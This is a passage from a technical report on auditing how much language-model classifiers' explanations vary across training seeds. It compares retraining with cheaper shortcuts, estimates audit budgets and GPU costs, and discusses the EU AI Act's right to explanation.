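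On six small tabular datasets, producing a model with Gaussian dropout was 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining. On two image networks it was 118 and about 3,000 times as fast. The paper's highest speedup, about 5,000 times, is relative to a slower method, adversarial weight perturbation. None of these figures includes the time to train the first model.

On the image networks, retraining found more varied models than dropout. The linear example with two features correlated at 0.9 suggests why. Raising the first weight and lowering the second by 0.2 each increases the loss by 0.8, which is within the margin of 1, but raising both by 0.2 increases it by 15.2. Random changes rarely follow a direction in which the loss rises so slowly, so they have to be small to stay within the margin, while retraining can produce a network much farther from the original.

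Altering several retrained models reveals more variation in predictions than altering only one. With 100 altered versions of one image network, a predicted probability could vary by as much as 0.5 for about 20% of images. That share rose to about 50% with 20 altered versions of each of five networks.

### Why a sample understates the spread

The range of a score across a set of models is the highest value minus the lowest. Adding a model can widen the range but never narrow it, so the range in a sample is at most the range in the full Rashomon set. If a word's score is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average range is 0.82 for ten models and 0.98 for 100. Finding rare extremes takes many more models. The same reasoning applies to checking whether at least one model disagrees. It doesn't apply to averages, such as the typical correlation between two explanations, which a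 sample can overestimate or underestimate.

The paper therefore ranks methods higher when they find more disagreement within the same margin. That makes sense for someone who wants to explore the whole Rashomon set. But an auditor who wants to know what a new seed would change needs a method that finds as much disagreement as retraining would, so finding too much is also an error. On bank marketing and mammogram data, retrained networks hardly disagreed, while dropout models disagreed often. Dropout may therefore overstate the effect of the seed in small networks and understate it in large ones.

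The result also depends on the dropout rate. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied models that an attacker trains to imitate another company's model. They applied dropout to a BERT classifier of financial news and sampled 500 models at each rate. At a rate of 1%, about 15% of the texts received a different label from at least one model. At 3% the share was 32%, and at the highest rates it reached 77 to 87%, depending on the attack. Without some retrained copies to show which rate is realistic, an auditor could get widely different answers by choosing different rates.

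### Searching for extreme models

Adversarial weight perturbation repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of one label for one input, and stops when the loss leaves the margin. It runs a separate search for each label of each input, so a test with 1,000 texts and two labels needs 2,000 searches. In the tabular experiments, this method found more disagreement than dropout or retraining, as expected of a search for extremes.

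An auditor could in principle apply the same search to an explanation by looking for the model within the margin that gives a particular word its lowest score. This would show how low the score can go within the margin, but not how often retraining would produce a score that low.

### Testing the neighbourhood of an input

Hamman and colleagues avoid creating other models. They had noticed that language models fine-tuned on simple artificial data gave wrong labels in scattered patches, even where the right label should have been obvious. The patches moved when the seed changed, so an input close to a patch in one copy might lie inside a patch in another.

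Their local stability score uses k random points near the input x, in the space of numbers that the model uses to represent text:

S(x) = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

Here f is the probability the model gives to the label it predicts for x. Suppose f(x) is 0.9, and five nearby points have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Their average is 0.79 and their average distance from 0.9 is 0.13, so the score is 0.79 − 0.13 = 0.66. The formula simplifies to f(x) minus twice the average drop at the nearby points, counting any rise as a drop of zero. In the example, that is 0.9 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.66.

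Hamman and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability that an ideal fine-tuned model gives the label is at least S(x) − ε, with a confidence of at least 1 − exp(−kε²/32), where k is the number of points. They used 30 points, for which the formula gives a confidence of only 21% at ε = 0.5. Reaching 95% at ε = 0.2 would take about 2,400 points per input, so the case for using 30 depends on experiments.

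In the main experiment, Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of T0 on 128 census records from the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured how much the copies disagreed on each test record, then checked how well several methods that need less computing ranked the records by disagreement.

| Method | Training, minutes | Evaluation, minutes | Total | Correlation with disagreement between pairs | Correlation with range of probabilities |
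|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining 100 copies | 456 | 95 | 551 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 4.6 | 978 | 982 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Dropout sampling | 4.6 | 102 | 107 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Local stability | 4.6 | 19 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The model's own confidence | 4.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Local stability was 23 times as fast as retraining and ranked the records in almost the same order. Dropout was only about five times as fast, because running the altered models on the test records took as long as running the retrained ones. In the 107 minutes that dropout took, an auditor could retrain and evaluate 19 copies of the model. Adversarial weight perturbation took almost twice as long as retraining and ranked the records less accurately than dropout.

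The savings grow when training takes longer. On the hospital records, training 40 copies would take 140 hours, while local stability takes 3.5 hours. Accuracy also varies between datasets. On a dataset about car purchases, local stability had a correlation of 0.91 with disagreement between pairs, compared with 0.26 for the model's confidence. On German credit data, the correlation was 0.54 for local stability, slightly below the 0.57 for confidence.

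### Using a few real copies

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine the neighbourhood test with a small group of fine-tuned copies. Their score for a two-label task is

c(x) = |average of f(x) − ½| − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

Here f is the probability of one fixed label. The first average is over all the copies, and the second is over all the copies and nearby points. Suppose five copies give "opinion" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.4. Their average is 0.78, which is 0.28 above the 0.5 boundary between the labels. If each copy's probability changes by 0.05 on average at the nearby points, the score is 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23. The highest possible score is 0.5.

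Researchers fine-tuned 100 models of similar accuracy for each task and compared small groups with the full hundred. In one task, the models decided whether two sentences meant the same thing, and cases with a low score went to a human reviewer. About 40% of the wrong predictions were not reviewed with a single model, compared with about 25% with three models and about 15% with all 100. Ten models were enough to get most of the improvement.

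Banerjee and colleagues also report that the local stability score did poorly on film reviews, where some texts with almost no disagreement scored close to 0. This would be expected if the score used the probability of "positive" even for clearly negative reviews. Hamman and colleagues use the probability of whichever label the model predicts, which would give such reviews scores close to 1. The poor result may therefore be due more to how Banerjee and colleagues applied the score than to the neighbourhood test.

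Using ten copies instead of 100 still takes more than a tenth of the computing, because each of the ten also has to process the nearby points. Banerjee and colleagues used 200 points per text. For the news-or-opinion task with 1,000 test articles, processing that many takes about four times as much computing as fine-tuning the copy. Ten copies would then take as much computing as 49 fine-tunings, about half as much as training 100 copies without the nearby points. With 30 points per text, they would take as much as 16 fine-tunings.

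Adapter ensembles also use a few trained copies. Manchingal and colleagues attached five LoRA adapters to one frozen language model. LoRA itself saves little arithmetic, so most of the saving comes from training five copies instead of 200. They tested whether the system's answers were correct. On multiple-choice questions, it committed to a single answer in 73 to 91% of cases, and 89 to 98% of those answers were right.

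Their rule for committing to an answer would suit explanations well. It avoids averaging the probabilities, because five adapters that each give a different answer high probability can have the same average as five that each spread probability evenly across the answers. An auditor could apply the rule to word scores, and name a word as the main reason only if its lowest score across the adapters is above the highest score of every other word. Five adapters would still be too few to rule out rare explanations.

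### Training fewer weights or storing them less precisely

In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, Bogaert and Standaert measured whether explanations become more stable when fine-tuning changes fewer bits of the model. They tried two methods. Freezing leaves the pretrained layers of CamemBERT unchanged and trains only a small classification head on top. Quantizing stores most of the weights in 4 bits each. For every version, they used 200 seeds, kept 100 equivalent copies and applied relevance propagation.

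Accuracy stayed between 95% and 97% in all versions. By their count, freezing reduced the number of bits almost 200-fold and quantizing almost 50-fold. Freezing made the explanations much more stable, as Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert also found, but quantizing tended to increase the variation slightly. This suggests that the number of bits alone doesn't determine stability.

Quantizing the copies would have saved little computation even if it had worked. Bogaert and Standaert quantized them after training, so they still had to fine-tune all 200. Smaller weights mainly reduce the memory needed to run and explain the copies.

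Freezing the pretrained model avoids nearly all of the computing needed for training. The model processes each training article once, and every copy reuses the result. By the FLOP rule, preparing the articles and training 200 heads takes about a fifth of the computing of one full fine-tuning. The auditor still has to explain the copies' predictions, which takes 6.7 hours for 100 copies at the speed that Bogaert and colleagues measured. The whole test would take about seven hours instead of 34.

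But the frozen copies rely on different words from the fully fine-tuned ones. In one short text, the frozen copies gave more weight to the word for "police officers", while the fully fine-tuned copies gave more to the phrase "according to the journalists". Bogaert and Standaert also warn that freezing hides the instability more than it removes it. All the frozen copies share the same pretrained layers, and pretraining with another seed might have produced quite different ones. They think freezing makes sense only if the frozen part can be explained another way, such as by linguistic analysis. As with LoRA, an auditor should test frozen copies only if the company deploys a frozen model.

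### From labels to explanations

The evidence for the other shortcuts concerns predictions, but a stability test compares explanations only on concordant inputs, where both models in a pair assign the same label. A score that predicts label disagreement therefore can't show whether the explanations differ on those inputs. For the article about the parliamentary motion, a high local stability score would have correctly indicated that the models agreed on the label, but not that their explanations conflicted.

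The shortcuts may still work. A text near a decision boundary may well have both unstable labels and unstable explanations, and some of that link may remain among texts with the same label. But Baltz and colleagues leave agreement between explanations as an open question, and Hamman and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues tested only predictions.

In a preliminary comparison in *The Attribution Impossibility*, adding random noise to the weights made about six times as many token pairs unstable as changing the fine-tuning seed did. This evidence is limited, but it means an auditor can't assume that random changes to the weights imitate retraining.

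Even a shortcut that imitated retraining perfectly would still require computing the explanations. The table compares tests that each use 100 equivalent models and 1,000 texts. The shortcut trains one model and makes 200 altered versions of it, 100 of which pass the accuracy check.

| Model and explanation method | GPU-hours with retraining | GPU-hours with shortcut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT, relevance propagation | 34 | 7 | 4.6 |
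| 70 billion parameters, gradients | 520 | 27 | 19 |
| 70 billion, Kernel SHAP with 200 subsets | 1,480 | 980 | 1.5 |
| 70 billion, integrated gradients with 300 steps | 4,900 | 4,400 | 1.1 |

A shortcut that replaces retraining is therefore most useful when the explanation method is fast or the training dataset is large. When the explanation method is slow, the shortcut reduces total computation only slightly, and the auditor would save more computation by choosing a faster method or explaining fewer texts.

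### An experiment that would test a shortcut

The news-or-opinion task is small enough to check a shortcut directly against retraining. Researchers would start with 100 equivalent copies of CamemBERT and explain each copy's predictions on all the concordant test articles. They would then split the copies into two groups of 50 and calculate each article's stability separately in each group. Because the groups differ only by chance, the correlation between their results would show the best agreement that any shortcut could reasonably achieve.

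The researchers would next choose ten of the copies and use dropout to create 50 altered versions of each, all within the accuracy limit. They would explain the same articles with these versions and calculate stability in the same way. Each set would have 50 models because the stability score depends on the number of explanations. Comparing the ten sets of results would show how much the shortcut's result depends on which copy the auditor starts from.

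To replace retraining, dropout would need to identify the same articles as unstable, find about the same average correlation between explanations, and produce the same competing reasons. If explanations from retrained copies split between quotation marks and political names, altered models whose explanations split between two conjunctions would be a poor substitute, even if the average correlation matched.

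The researchers should choose the dropout rate on half of the articles, test it on the rest, and then apply it unchanged to other tasks. The John-or-James sentences would be a good control, because their explanations are almost identical across retrained copies and should be across altered models too. The astrophysics and number theory abstracts would show whether dropout also finds more stable explanations where retraining does.

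The same data could test a version of local stability designed for explanations. It would compare attributions from one copy of the model at 30 nearby points, rather than probabilities. This would require 30 explanations per article instead of 100, and no retraining.

At the speeds Bogaert and colleagues measured, the retrained copies would take 34 hours and the dropout models about 36, if half of them pass the accuracy check. The main experiment would therefore take about three days on one workstation processor. Even at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, it would cost less than $200.

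A test of dropout should also compare it with retraining for the same computing time. Testing 50 dropout versions of one copy takes about 3.7 hours, enough to train, check and explain about 11 equivalent retrained copies. If those 11 copies predict the results of the other retrained copies better than the 50 dropout versions do, dropout isn't worth using for this task.

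## What can an auditor afford, and how should the budget be spent?

No shortcut has yet reproduced the explanations of retrained copies, so an auditor should plan to retrain. Most organisations can afford the computing if the model has up to about 8 billion parameters and the training dataset is small. Getting the training data and recipe is often harder, because the owner may refuse to share them.

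### Three budgets

The table applies the cost formula to a university group with one workstation processor, a regulator that checks 100 deployed classifiers a year, and a developer that tests its own model at each release. Each explains 1,000 texts per copy, and half the copies pass the equivalence test. The table excludes pretraining because all copies start from the same pretrained model.

| | University group | Regulator | Developer |
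|---|---|---|---|
| Model | CamemBERT, 110 million parameters | 100 classifiers, 8 billion each | Own model, 8 billion |
| Copies trained | 200 | 200 per classifier | 40 per release |
| Copies explained | 100 | 100 per classifier | 20 per release |
| Training, M·F | 27 hours | 15,300 hours | 2,300 hours |
| Accuracy checks, M·V | 0.5 hours | 300 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Explanations, m·T·E | 6.7 hours | 17,900 hours | 36 hours |
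| Total | 34 hours | 33,500 hours | 2,340 hours |
| Cost at $2.74 an hour | Own processor | $92,000 | $6,400 |

Bogaert and colleagues measured the hours used for the university group. Each of the regulator's classifiers has a training set the size of the news-or-opinion corpus. Fine-tuning runs at 15% utilisation, and integrated gradients takes 6.45 seconds per text, the time reported for Llama 3.1 8B. The developer trains each copy by reinforcement learning, which takes about 58 hours.

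Fine-tuning makes up four fifths of the university group's total. The group could run almost five such tests in a week, and explaining more texts would add little.

The regulator spends slightly more on explanations than on training. Switching the explanation method to input × gradient would cut the total cost from $92,000 to about $48,000, but on film reviews that method did no better than random scores. The full $92,000 would pay for only about four H100s running all year, and is probably less than the regulator would pay the staff who have to rebuild 100 different training programs.

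For the developer, training takes 98% of the time. This figure applies only if the copies share one pretrained model. Pretraining a model of this size on 3.3 trillion tokens, as in the European Commission's example, takes about 148,000 H100-hours at 30% utilisation, or $406,000. Pretraining all 40 copies separately would cost $16 million per release.

Developers often train several candidate models before choosing one, so they may already have some of the copies they need. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* suggests collecting a comparison group at that stage, and Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest storing a few alternative models of similar accuracy. If the candidates differ in settings as well as seeds, comparing them would measure more than the effect of the seed, so the developer should record what changed.

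Anyone who rents processors should also budget for price changes. The average H100 rental price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed close to $2.80 until March 2026. Another price measure rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September 2026, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). That rise would have increased the regulator's bill from $90,000 to $110,000.

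### What each level of access allows

Retraining a classifier requires the pretrained model, the training data and the training procedure. An outside auditor often has none of these and can only send texts to the deployed model and read its answers.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can measure |
|---|---|
| Queries to the deployed model | Explanations of that model, by hiding words; differences between its successive versions |
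| The deployed model's weights as well | Explanations that need less computing, such as gradients; local stability; dropout versions |
| The pretrained model, training data and recipe as well | The effect of the fine-tuning seed |
| The pretraining data and program as well | The effect of the pretraining seed |

An auditor who can only query the model can save a fixed set of texts and explain the model's answers to them again after each update, treating each updated version as another copy. The comparison is loose because the training data may have changed too, but it shows how long an explanation given to a customer is likely to hold. The auditor could also train copies on the deployed model's answers. These would show how much explanations vary under the auditor's training procedure, which may be quite different from how much they vary under the owner's.

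An auditor who has the weights but no training data must use methods that avoid retraining. Dropout also requires some labelled texts to check the accuracy of the altered versions of the model.

Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, doubt that training many models is always feasible. Their example is HireVue, a recruitment company that assesses candidates from written answers and video interviews. They consider its models too complex to train many times, but don't estimate the cost. For the written answers, fine-tuning 200 copies of a model with 8 billion parameters might cost only a few hundred dollars, but an outside auditor would need HireVue's data. Ganesh and colleagues also point out that collecting new data can be expensive, and that models trained on the same dataset share any arbitrariness in it.

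The owner could train the copies and let the auditor query them, keeping the training data private. The auditor should choose the seeds beforehand and keep the test texts secret so the owner can't pick copies that happen to agree. The auditor could then watch the owner retrain a few copies and check that they match the originals. If the owner had replaced 10 of 40 copies, a random sample of five would have a 78% chance of including at least one replacement.

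### More copies or more texts?

Suppose the university group has 24 hours of processor time and wants to estimate the average stability of CamemBERT's explanations. Each equivalent copy takes about 16 minutes because the group has to train two models to get one that is equivalent. Each explanation takes 0.24 seconds.

The group could begin with a pilot of 40 copies, which takes about five and a half hours and should yield 20 equivalent ones. The group can use these to estimate σ, the standard deviation that determines how many copies it needs. An estimate from 20 copies is rough, so if it is 0.3, the true value probably lies between 0.23 and 0.44. A half-width of 0.1 on a single text would then require somewhere between 21 and 77 copies, with 36 as the best guess.

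The pilot also shows whether the uncertainty in the overall average comes mainly from the copies or from the texts. Let a be the variance between copies, after averaging each copy's scores over all texts, and b the variance between texts, after averaging over all copies. With m copies and T texts, the half-width of the interval around the overall average is roughly

2√(a/m + b/T)

If a is 0.01 and b is 0.04, the group has these options:

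| Texts explained | Equivalent copies in 24 hours | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 86 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 0.027 |
| 5,000 | 38 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 0.041 |

Going from ten texts to 1,000 costs the group only 18 copies and makes the estimate almost five times as precise. Beyond that, the loss of copies outweighs the benefit of more texts. The best number of texts is approximately

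T = √(b × budget / (a × E))

With a budget of 1,440 minutes and 0.004 minutes per explanation, the formula gives 1,200 as the best number of texts. Training time doesn't appear in the formula. It limits how many copies the group can train but hardly affects the best number of texts. If each explanation took 100 times as long, the best number would fall to 120.

The group would therefore train another 100 copies after the pilot and use the 70 or so that pass to explain about 1,000 texts. It can keep the pilot copies as long as it doesn't change the recipe or the rules for comparing explanations after seeing the first results.

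This division suits a claim about the classifier as a whole. For a single contested decision, extra texts don't help, so the group should spend all its time on copies.

### Screening before a full test

The regulator could save most of its $92,000 by testing in two stages. It would first train 16 copies of each classifier and explain 200 texts with the eight or so that pass. This stage would take about 15 hours per classifier and cost $4,200 for all 100. It would then fully test 20 of the classifiers, reusing the first copies, which would bring the total to about $22,000.

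The regulator then has to choose those 20. If the first eight copies give different main reasons for many texts, the explanations are unstable, and testing more copies would only measure how unstable they are. If all eight agree on a text, up to 31% of all possible copies could still disagree, so a classifier that has passed only the first stage should not get a certificate of stability. A full test is therefore most useful when the first result is unclear, or when the owner claims the explanations are stable and the regulator wants to verify that claim.

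Screening can also select individual decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes scoring the reliability of each case's explanation by the rank correlation between two models' explanations, averaged over all pairs of models. Above 0.7, a company could report the explanation. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it should call the explanation tentative, and below 0.5, it should not present any single explanation as definitive.

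In the paper's test, the score was computed from four models and the result was compared with a fifth. The fifth agreed in 89% of cases that scored above 0.7 and in 34% of those below 0.5. The paper describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees. The limits were set using tabular data and models of different kinds, so they may not suit copies of a language model. If they did, both short news texts in the first CamemBERT study would fall below 0.5.

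Sending doubtful cases to human reviewers can cost more than the computing. Banerjee and colleagues capped the share of cases for human review at the models' error rate plus 15 percentage points, then chose the strictest threshold within that limit. With an error rate of 10%, up to a quarter of cases would go to a reviewer. For 10,000 decisions, that is up to 2,500 reviews, which would take more than 400 hours at ten minutes each. They were looking for wrong predictions, but reviewing unstable explanations would create the same kind of workload.

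### Reporting a distribution

Once the copies exist, reporting how their explanations vary takes no further computing. For the article about the parliamentary motion, an auditor might report that quotation marks scored highest in 41 of 70 copies, political names in 22 and other words in seven. (These numbers are invented.) A reader would see that the classifier's training doesn't determine the main reason.

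An average over the copies would hide disagreement between them. Laberge and colleagues propose a stricter summary, which ranks one feature above another only if all the accepted models do. It is shorter than a full distribution and easier to defend, but it may rank very few features when the models disagree widely.

A loan applicant still needs to know what the deployed model did. The lender could give that model's explanation and mark the reasons that also appear in, say, 90% of the copies. The applicant could then tell which reasons are likely to remain after the next retraining.

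### Would a simpler model be better?

An organisation could avoid the stability test by deploying a linear model, whose explanations don't change with the seed, but saving computing time is a weak reason to switch. On the news-or-opinion task, the linear model made between 42 and 77 more mistakes per 1,000 articles than the CamemBERT copies. The whole CamemBERT test takes 34 hours and costs $93 at the H100 price. Over 100,000 articles, the switch would save that $93 but add 4,200 to 7,700 mistakes, a saving of one or two cents per extra mistake.

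Repeatability is a better reason to choose a linear model. A stability test can detect variation in CamemBERT's explanations but not remove it. Everyone who refits a linear model on the same data gets the same explanation, and some organisations may accept more mistakes in return.

Using a linear model to explain a language model that stays in service is different from replacing the language model with a linear one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* also compared small neural networks with linear and decision-tree models, again on tables of data.

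| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 47% |

A linear model's explanation often differs from a neural network's, even when both predict the same label. But explanations from two neural networks with different seeds agreed only slightly better, so the seed may matter almost as much as the kind of model, at least for these small networks. The paper did not test language models.

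An auditor can partly cancel differences due to the seed by averaging over many copies, but a linear model systematically leaves out features that matter only in combination, because it adds up separate contributions. In a linear model that counts words, for example, "good" contributes the same amount whether or not "not" comes before it.

The choice can also change what an audit finds. One comparison covered 200 people for whom a logistic regression and XGBoost, a tree model, made the same prediction about income. For 99.5% of them, at least one of the three main reasons differed. XGBoost consistently relied on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor who used the logistic regression to check XGBoost for sex discrimination would have seen sex among the main reasons, a warning sign that was absent from XGBoost's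 own explanations.

The paper also reports that two XGBoost models trained with different seeds gave identical explanations, and concludes that training variation doesn't contribute to the gap between kinds of model. This control is probably weaker than it looks, because the seed changes almost nothing under XGBoost's default settings. The result doesn't show what would happen with models whose training depends on the seed.

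### Language models with built-in explanations

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes another approach: fixing the terms of the explanation during training. Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Before training the model, the researchers compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label text with them. They used this program to annotate over a trillion tokens.

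Steerling-8B has an extra module between its main network and its output layer. The module expresses the model's internal state as a sum of concepts, so an auditor can calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to an output. The model also learns by filling in masked tokens, which makes it used to inputs with missing words. Explanation methods that hide words should suit it better than they suit an ordinary model.

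The module makes up 4% of the parameters. It reduced performance slightly, and the loss didn't grow with the size of the training run across a thousandfold range of computing. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

For a stability test, the main advantage would be that all copies of the model share a list of concepts. An auditor could check directly whether the copies give "quoted speech" the same weight, without training a dictionary of features for each copy. But two copies could still reach the same answer through different concepts, even if the explanation of each copy is exact. Part of the model's computation can also bypass the named concepts.

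Testing stability across fine-tuning seeds would be affordable, but pretraining seeds would be expensive. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens before its final training stage. Each new pretrained copy would take about 61,000 H100-hours under the 6-FLOP rule at 30% utilisation and cost $166,000, not counting the concept labels. The method also can't be added to a classifier already in use, so an organisation would have to replace its model.

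### What the law requires

The *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether that explanation is stable. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in employment and education. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Recital 171 adds that the explanation should help people exercise their rights.

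A correct explanation of the deployed model would probably satisfy this wording. An applicant could object that a reason which changes with a random number is not a main element of the decision, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

The starting date is also less clear than it was. *Article 86*, an online copy of the provision, gives 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that these rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

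Another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, explains that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their old dates, so Article 86 may already apply. Its practical effect is probably small for now, because under a transitional rule the Act covers most high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

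The Act's closest thing to a requirement for retrained copies is the duty in Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV to document performance for "specific persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues base their conflict ratio on this duty, but they present the ratio as only one possible way to comply, and it concerns predictions, not explanations. The full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could reasonably argue that group figures, such as accuracy for each age group, are enough.

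Technical standards could still be more specific than the Act. A system that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one of these standards had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). The others are still in development, and one could require tests across retrained copies.

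Ganesh and colleagues argue that Canadian anti-discrimination law could apply if arbitrary differences between models affect a protected group more than others. This too is a legal argument, not an existing duty to retrain.

Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The training data and recipe usually belong to the provider that built it. A bank that buys a credit classifier may therefore have to explain decisions without being able to test how stable its explanations are. The bank could ask for a purchase contract that requires such a test, specifies the number of copies and the texts, and lets the bank choose the seeds.
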